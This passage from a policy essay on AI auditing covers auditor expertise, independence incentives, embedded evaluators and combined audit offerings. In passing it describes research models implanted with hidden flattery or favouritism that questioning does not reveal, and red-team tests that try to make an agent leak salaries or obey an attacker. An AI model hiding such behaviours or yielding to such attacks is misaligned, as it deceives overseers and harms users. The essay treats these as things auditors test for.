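Chiodo's comparison goes too far, though. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts with software, so large records can be valuable to an auditor with the right tools. Staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. An auditor needs to check what staff say against the records and ask staff what the records mean.

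This argument partly favours accountants, who routinely interview clients' staff. But Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly question the people in that role. An accountant who asks how a company trained its model may not be able to tell a good answer from an evasive one. By that standard, auditing a frontier developer would take a large team of people whom the developers also want to hire.

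Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies with roughly the same access as the companies' own risk teams. This would solve much of the problem of reaching people at the companies. Chiodo worried that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it harder to criticise them.

Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could reasonably use records of real use to find existing faults and tests to look for future ones.

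### What the research literature shows

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on "system integration audits", which examine how a model works with the data, software and people around it. For instance, an auditor might check whether a hospital's software sends patient records to a diagnostic model in the right format, and whether doctors know when to overrule the result.

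The researchers screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They compared these with aviation, where independent auditors follow established standards:

- **Who does the audit.** Over half of the documents specify no explicit auditor role. Nearly three-quarters rely on people inside the organisation.
- **Which standard applies.** Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, which means at most two of the 58.
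- **Whether anyone has done it.** About two-thirds propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one.

Some of the documents also cover less than they claim to. One describes an audit of systems for classifying skin cancer, but the audit measures only the models' accuracy. A hospital would also need to know whether doctors use the results correctly.

These findings are good evidence that research on this kind of audit is immature, but weaker evidence about auditing as a business. The review covered only English-language work found in academic databases in November 2024, and it left out the published standards of two major standards bodies. A company that hires auditors under a confidential contract would not appear in it. It is also unsurprising that a paper proposing a new method names no auditor, since nobody has carried out the audit yet.

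The review also contains little about which profession would audit AI better. An accounting firm already works as an auditor and is used to following standards, but it would still have to find or write one for the AI. Only 29.3% of the documents cover general-purpose, generative or similar systems, so even a specialist would find few tested methods for the newest products.

Verma and colleagues cite a 2024 interview study of 35 working auditors, which also found that the many available tools do not adequately support holding AI developers to account.

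### How many auditors there are

The best-known specialist organisations are small. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to a Business Insider report relayed in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed but that a shortage of talent was holding it back. She ideally wanted a team many times larger.

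At the top salary, four people working for three months would cost about $500,000, not including computing, legal work or office space. That is near the upper end of what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost. If METR divided its entire staff among the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would get fewer than six people, including any who do not test models.

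Other specialists include Apollo Research, Transluce, and the government testing bodies in the UK and the United States. Smaller commercial firms such as Holistic AI and BABL AI mostly audit companies that use AI, so their experience may not apply to auditing frontier developers. Europe's notified bodies for medical devices face a similar shortage.

Demand for auditors is growing faster than new ones can be trained, partly because of the accord's December deadline for hiring them. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts proposal that would give independent organisations early access to models and the power to question developers. Irwin reports that too few people are qualified for a regime that strong, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Political objections could shrink the pool further. *Inside the scramble for trusted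 AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing to launch AI assurance services (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). They hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social reporting. Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded range of AI controls and assurance services in August 2026. KPMG's services include independent assurance and third-party assessments, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

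These firms can put many more people on AI work than METR can. But Deloitte and KPMG are mainly targeting businesses that adopt AI, where the shortage is probably less severe. Their announcements describe what they are selling and give no evidence of how many faults their staff would find in a model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting from universities, where graduate students and researchers already have many of the technical skills. They also propose a basic qualification for all auditors of frontier AI, with extra endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do technical work under an accredited auditor. This seems quicker than training every accountant in AI research or every AI researcher in accounting, but someone would have to write the syllabus while audit methods are still changing.

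*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a trial in which 71 auditors worked both with and without AI agents. Good AI tools could let a small team test more, but the developers who have to act on the findings would still need to know what the agents tested and whether someone else could repeat those tests.

### Giving both kinds of auditor the same system

A test of accountants and AI specialists on the same systems, like the planted-fault trial for bank examiners, could settle much of the disagreement. Part of the material for it already exists. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models in which they had implanted hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring someone's interests. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. The researchers have used the models to compare auditing tools and could also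 use them to compare auditors.

One team could be accountants with a few months' training in AI, another could be AI specialists with a few months' training in audit, and a third could include people from both professions. The researchers would count the hidden behaviours each team found and its false alarms. To test the quality of the evidence, they could also give each team's notes to an uninvolved auditor and see whether that person reached the same conclusion.

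The comparison would need many models. If the accountants found the fault in 8 of 20 models and the specialists in 12 of 20, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three if the teams were equally good. With similar success rates across all 56 models, it would appear less than one time in 20. Using several teams of each kind would be better still, because one very skilled member could account for a single team's success.

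AuditBench tests only the skill of finding faults in a model. A fair trial would also include faults in an organisation, such as a missing approval, an altered test record or an engineer who mentions a known problem only if asked. Accountants might be much better at finding those.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The trial with 71 auditors shows that controlled experiments on auditors are practical, but it compared auditors working with and without AI help rather than members of different professions. The White House accord will not provide the comparison by itself. If one company hires an accounting firm and another hires METR, any difference in the findings could come from differences between the companies. At least one developer would have to let both auditors examine the same models and records, without seeing each other's work, and publish both reports.

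## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A skilled auditor may find a fault and still leave it out of the report, because the company that hired them usually wants a good result and decides who gets next year's contract. Accountants and AI specialists both face this pressure. Evidence from other industries suggests that an auditor's independence depends less on their profession than on who picks and pays them, who sets the scope, and what happens after they report.

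### When an outside audit is really a self-audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit systems in the United States, including those for company accounts, organic food and nursing homes. Ten of them use third-party auditors. In six of the ten, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited (formally recognized as competent and impartial). In the other four, a regulator chooses the auditors, who are public officials. None of the systems has a regulator assign private auditors.

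Raji and colleagues warn that an audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", their term for a company auditing itself, if the company also decides what the auditor may examine and little happens afterwards.

Two vendors of AI hiring tools hired auditors who understood algorithms, but both vendors still influenced their audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy that specialises in algorithms. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The other vendor, Pymetrics, helped frame the questions that its auditors would ask.

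Established firms have had similar trouble. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found PwC's factory inspections had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Follow-up audits can also catch problems that a single audit would miss. Repeated outside audits of Facebook showed that its job and housing advertisements still discriminated against minority users after the company had indicated that this would stop.

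### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

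Each plant had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, required their members to have relevant degrees, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably skipped some readings.

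The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
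- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had some readings repeated at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

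Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell by about 80%, to around 5%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ). If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a mid-range plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

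Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. False reporting continued on a smaller scale. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

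### How far the result carries over to AI

New York City's bias audits are a fairly close match. They involve many employers and a number of auditors, and a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicant records. The city could assign auditors, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have someone repeat one audit in five.

Back-checks would work less well for frontier AI developers. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring the chance that a model will resist human control. Two honest teams could therefore reach different answers, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team might reward auditors for guessing that team's answer. Back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether the developer tested the version it released.

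The small number of auditors is also a problem. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few organisations can test frontier models in depth. Choosing at random between two or three evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but it might assign a biosecurity group to a cybersecurity problem.

Honest reports also did more good in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about one plant in ten. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so even honest audits there might change little.

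Better incentives also cannot supply missing expertise. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure smoke and often chose not to do it properly.

### The incentive as an inequality

A simple rule captures much of the problem. A self-interested auditor reports a bad result truthfully when

**p × L > V**

Here, *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens, and *V* is the value of keeping the client. The rule assumes that a client who gets a bad report will leave.

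In an invented example, an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from an AI company and expects to keep it as a client for five years, so *V* is $1 million. If the firm hides a serious fault, it has a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost it $5 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $250,000, which is less than *V*, so the firm is better off financially if it hides the fault. The table shows how this changes, again with invented numbers.

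| Change to the arrangement | Expected penalty (p × L) | Value of the client (V) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $1 million | No |
| The firm also earns $300,000 a year from consulting for the client | $250,000 | $2.5 million | No |
| The firm must leave after two years | $250,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Someone reliably rechecks a quarter of audits | $1.25 million | $1 million | Yes |
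| A public body assigns the firm and pays it from a pool | $250,000 | Close to zero | Yes |

Expertise affects *p*, even though the rule does not include the auditor's profession. If the people who recheck a quarter of audits know so little about AI that they spot only a third of the hidden faults, *p* falls to about 8% and the expected penalty to about $417,000, which makes hiding the fault profitable again. The person checking the auditor may therefore need AI expertise as much as the auditor does.

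Even if auditors are assigned and paid from a pool, the company could secretly offer the auditor $300,000, which is more than the expected penalty of $250,000. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about Gujarat, where side payments could have undermined the effect of higher fees if nobody had repeated the readings. Repeating the readings would also have been weak on its own, because plants could still have rehired auditors known for leniency.

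Real auditors are not this calculating. Many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them, while others might talk themselves into a favourable view of a client they like. The penalty is also limited by what the firm has, since a small firm with $2 million cannot lose $5 million. A large accounting firm has more to lose, but Arthur Andersen was a large firm and still collapsed.

### Accountants and aircraft certifiers under the same pressure

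In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Raji and colleagues report that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, are widely blamed for contributing to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Besides creating the PCAOB, the law stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate. It also moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of its board, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken in favour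 of it.

The reform seems to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which PCAOB inspections drove some weaker auditors out of the market, and another in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But complying with the law's financial reporting requirements was expensive, averaging $2.2 million per listed company, according to a third study.

Financial audits still have serious weaknesses. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, up from 34% in 2021. The share fell to 39% in 2024, and to 20% for the Big Four. These percentages overstate the problem, since the PCAOB mostly picks riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. The PCAOB responded with larger fines and a new quality-control standard, but later postponed the standard's start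 date. The fines may have contributed to the improvement in 2024, which came before the standard took effect.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from safety certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work while the companies pay them. The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

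In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere. A group of experts found in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible, for example through decisions about pay. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. Changes to design certification would not have prevented this.

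Assessing AI within existing audits would not remove the conflict of interest. A bank's accountants depend on the bank's fees, and European manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies. Public audit offices are in a better position because legislatures fund them. Bank supervisors fall in between. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can sometimes change supervisors by changing its type of licence. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the financial crisis.

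### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

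Amodei's reasoning starts from the limits of self-reporting. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR took no payment for an assessment it published the next month, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR therefore had no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access.

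In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside.

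News coverage, such as Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the evaluators' access permanent, but no outside body can hold Anthropic to a voluntary promise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

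The comparison with banking is weak on the most important point, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank cannot remove them. Even so, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. METR's staff have fewer protections and face similar social pressure.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has not captured METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thus publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that matters to the company. However, the disagreement did not force Anthropic to delay a product, which would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

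A law could prevent a company from withdrawing evaluators' access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The law would also have to specify who picks the evaluators, because a developer required to admit them could otherwise choose the friendliest candidates.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings and no other significant business with AI companies. They also want each developer to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

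Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar conditions, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But it names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models, so it would probably fail the letter's test on other business. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it had other income to protect. Anthropic could avoid doubts about Accenture's independence by choosing evaluators that do not sell services based on its products, though the partnership does not show that Accenture's work is poor.

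### The dispute over redaction

METR's first assessment under wide access shows how much control a company can keep. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

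Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic has a legitimate reason for the redactions. If it has found a faster way to train models, publishing the method could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more in a particular case. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible readings, according to METR, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

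METR did keep the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to share its main conclusions about risk freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than leaving the gaps undisclosed, because readers know how much they have to take on trust.

Redaction also lowers *p* in the inequality, because fewer people can catch an evaluator's mistake or lenient judgment. One solution would be to give the full report to a public body, or to a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy. Illinois has not done this, since its officials will receive the redacted version. Raji and colleagues suggest registering every audit report and giving summaries to the public or to vetted applicants. They also describe how the PCAOB withholds some criticisms of an audit firm for 12 months and publishes them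 only if the firm has not fixed the problem. Unlike permanent redaction, this gives the firm a reason to improve.

### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies act on different parts of the inequality.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentive | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooled fees** | The company has no payment to withhold | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Someone must set and collect the fees |
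| **Assigned auditors** | The company cannot shop for leniency | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | There are few qualified evaluators to assign |
| **Rotation** | Each client is worth less | Mixed | A new auditor must learn a complicated system |
| **Accreditation** | The auditor has a status to lose | Training helps, but stricter licensing often does not | Nobody has agreed what auditors must know |
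| **A public body that oversees auditors** | Bad work is easier to catch and punish | PCAOB inspections improved audits | The body needs staff who can repeat AI tests |

Rotation addresses a real problem, because auditors in a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that Raji and colleagues cite were more lenient at places they had inspected before. But rotation also loses what auditors have learned about how a client works. A newcomer to a frontier developer could spend months finding out where the test records are. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation on its own is probably a weak remedy.

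Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors, and training makes their work more consistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review improved inspectors' accuracy and consistency. However, several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality, and certification didn't ensure reliable audits in Gujarat. Accreditation helps most when someone checks the auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation.

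Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board for AI auditors, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board could discipline auditors, decide whether to require rotation, and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They also see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer but lets the developer choose the auditor. The White House accord does not define independence.

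Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a shared fund looks like the best starting point, provided someone also rechecks part of their work. The cost would be manageable. Suppose each of the six companies in the accord had a level 2 audit at $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and rechecking a fifth of the work added 20%. The total would be $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. A compulsory levy could cover it. Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's budget in a similar way, and they cannot withhold the money when they dislike an inspection.

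Finding people to do the rechecks would be harder, because many of those who could repeat a frontier evaluator's tests already work for the evaluators or the developers. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could do some of the rechecks, since no developer chooses or pays them. But they would need a legal right to see the same models and records as the first auditor.

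## When each arrangement fits and how they can be combined

Anyone deciding how to have an AI system audited can work through five questions in order:

1. Does a competent auditor with a legal right of access already reach the system?
2. Would the harm fall within that auditor's field?
3. Can anyone state in advance what counts as a pass?
4. Does the system change faster than the auditor returns?
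5. How bad would it be to miss a fault?

The choice between an integrated audit and a specialised one depends mostly on whether an existing auditor has the necessary access and whether the harm falls within that auditor's field. If an auditor has access but lacks the skill, hiring experts is usually quicker than creating a new audit. If no auditor has access, or the harm lies outside every existing auditor's field, lawmakers have to widen an existing audit or create a new one.

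The other answers affect how the audit works. Without an agreed pass mark, an auditor can still report narrow facts, but a certificate would mean little. Speed determines how often checks are needed. Severity determines how much checking is worth paying for, and whether to let the company choose its own auditor.

The order matters because a legislature that considered severity first might create a new audit for every frightening use of AI, including tumour-detection software, which device reviewers already examine.

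### What nine other industries suggest

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems, nearly all of them American, to assess whether public bodies or private firms should audit the most advanced general-purpose AI. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The choice between public and private auditors is directly relevant to severity, though it is separate from the choice between specialised and integrated audits.

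An audit can be divided into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Different people can do different steps. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors.

To decide who should do an audit, Stein and colleagues start with "criticality", which rises with the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. When criticality is high, they want a public body to do the audit or appoint a private auditor to do it. They would let a company pick its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standard.

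The next step is to consider efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skill and access for the work or could get them most easily. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do and little of the information is sensitive. The last step is to choose the kind of auditor that fits these needs.

One worked example is cybersecurity at nuclear plants, where the possible harm and the sensitivity of the information are rated high, and the uncertainty and cost of verification are rated medium. Public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with the plants' own staff. Because a few companies dominate the industry, a public body can keep up even if it cannot hire quickly.

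Across the nine industries, public bodies did more of the auditing in those that were more critical and dominated by a few companies. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit security and governance, and run tests that need only a model's outputs. A public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

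These industries are a weak guide to AI. The researchers recorded who does the audits but did not measure whether the audits work. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Nine cases also cannot show that criticality caused the differences, and the researchers acknowledge that politics and history shaped each system. Some of their measures are rough, such as estimating the uncertainty of a risk from the length of the international standards on it and the share still in development.

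They also left out audits of AI products, so their advice applies directly to a frontier developer but only by analogy to a loan model or a hiring tool. None of their factors measures how quickly a product changes after approval, so any answer about speed has to come from experience with AI itself.

Their support for publicly appointed auditors fits the evidence from Gujarat, but American regulators have little experience of assigning private auditors.

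### Five systems, and where the answers conflict

The table applies the five questions to five kinds of system.

| System | Who already has access? | Is the harm in their field? | Can anyone state a pass? | Does it change faster than the audit? | What if the auditor misses a fault? | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank's credit model** | Bank examiners and accountants | Yes for examiners; accountants look only at the accounts | Yes for losses, partly for fairness | Sometimes, if the bank retrains it often | Unfair refusals or large losses | Integrated, with a specialist to test fairness |
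| **AI diagnostic device** | A notified body or the FDA | Yes | Yes, such as a minimum detection rate | Not if updates stay within an approved plan | Doctors miss an illness | Integrated, with reviewers qualified in AI |
| **Welfare-eligibility algorithm** | The public audit office | Yes | Mostly, from the benefit rules | Often, because the office may not return for years | People wrongly lose income | Integrated, with internal audit between visits |
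| **Hiring tool** | Usually nobody on a routine basis | No routine auditor | Yes, if the law sets a minimum | Often | Many employers reject the same good candidates | Specialised, with results sent to the employment regulator |
| **Frontier developer** | Nobody for safety as a whole | No | Only for narrow facts | Yes | Possibly a catastrophe | Specialised and publicly appointed, with a public body for the most sensitive tests |

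Accountants are becoming more likely to notice the bank's model. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, issued guidance on AI in financial audits. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that the AICPA advises auditors to find out early how much a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. An auditor who follows this advice should find the loan model, but testing it for unfairness is still the bank examiner's job.

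The hiring tool fails the first question, which is a fair reason for a separate audit like the one New York City's Local Law 144 requires, but the city was wrong to leave out a minimum score.

The answers conflict for the welfare algorithm. The audit office has the access, the mandate and most of the criteria, but it may audit too rarely. Suppose the ministry changes how its algorithm counts income, and the algorithm then wrongly refuses 2% of 500,000 claims a year. If the auditors return after three years, it will have wrongly refused 30,000 claims. Hiring an outside AI firm for a single audit would not fix this, because that firm would leave too. A better arrangement would keep the audit office and have the ministry's internal auditors test a sample of decisions every month, with the audit office checking their work.

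The frontier developer is a harder case because the possible harm is a reason to audit even though the lack of a pass mark is a reason to avoid certificates. An auditor can report narrow facts without giving an overall verdict on safety. The severity of the possible harm also favours a public body, if it can find the staff. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff could help explain the system, but they should have no part in judging the evidence.

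A rough calculation can show how severe a fault must be to justify a second audit. If 2% of audited systems still have a serious fault after a first audit, and a second auditor would catch half of these faults for $300,000 per system, then second audits would prevent one serious fault for every 100 systems, at a cost of $30 million. They would be worth the money if a fault typically did more than $30 million of damage. A chatbot fault that costs customers $70,000 is far below this threshold, while a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage is far above it. For frontier AI, nobody knows with much confidence what share of systems have serious faults after a first audit or what share of those faults a second auditor would catch, so the calculation shows only roughly when a second audit makes sense.

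### A specialist under the existing auditor's mandate

One way to combine the two arrangements is for the existing auditor to keep the legal powers and sign the conclusion, while AI specialists run the tests it cannot. For example, a bank examiner could bring in a statistician to compare a loan model's errors across districts, if the law lets the examiner share confidential records. The examiner would then decide whether any differences broke lending law.

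American accountants are trying a commercial version. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint offering. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of two existing checks.

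One check is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls over areas such as security and privacy. SOC reports give the provider's customers independent assurance that the controls over their data are well designed and work (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). The other check is AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Schellman, the accounting firm that Desai runs, works alongside AIUC's technical testers, who put agents through thousands of hostile scenarios and repeat the tests every quarter.

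Suppose a company sells an agent that answers employees' questions about their pay. The accountant checks whether former staff can still log in and rewrite the agent's instructions. The technical tester pretends to be a manager, a colleague or a computer technician, and tries to make the agent reveal someone else's salary. Both checks matter because an agent on secure servers can still give salaries to anyone with a plausible story, and good test results no longer hold if a former employee can change the instructions the next day.

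KPMG put one of its agents through AIUC-1. CFO Dive reported that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it state falsehoods or follow an attacker's instructions, and that KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If 900 tests were a random sample of an agent's work, an agent with a critical failure rate of 1 in 300 would get a clean result only about one time in 20. An agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result about 40% of the time, yet at 100,000 tasks a month it would have about 100 critical failures every month. Real testers choose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower than in testing, but they can test only the attacks they have thought of.

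AIUC runs the standard, accredits the auditors, carries out technical tests and sells insurance, roles that are usually separate in financial auditing. Selling insurance could give AIUC a reason to test agents properly, since it would have to pay when one fails. But if another insurer bears most of the loss, AIUC would gain mainly from issuing more certificates. KPMG, which holds a certificate and sells AI assurance, also has a say in what the certificate requires because it joined the consortium that helps shape the standard.

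The accounting half also has problems. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that accountants often sign SOC reports within days or weeks, and that those who accept referrals may face conflicts of interest. A poor report can leave a company unaware of its weaknesses. Adding good AI tests to a rushed examination would not fix the examination, and might make the combined report look more reliable than it is.

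The criteria are also changing. The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). AIUC updates its standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an existing audit firm provisionally accredited to audit against it. Frequent updates suit a fast-changing technology, but customers will need to check which version an agent passed.

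The joint offering is still a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Useful results would include how many agents fail and how many of the faults a SOC 2 examination alone would have missed. Even good results would not fully test this way of combining audits, because companies choose to buy the service. The offering combines the skills of two professions, but it does not give auditors a bank examiner's right to enter a company that does not want an audit.

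### One audit of the model for many sector auditors

Many organisations build products on the same general-purpose model. A specialist could audit that model once, and the auditors of banks, hospitals and agencies could then rely on the report, much as they rely on reports about payroll processors.

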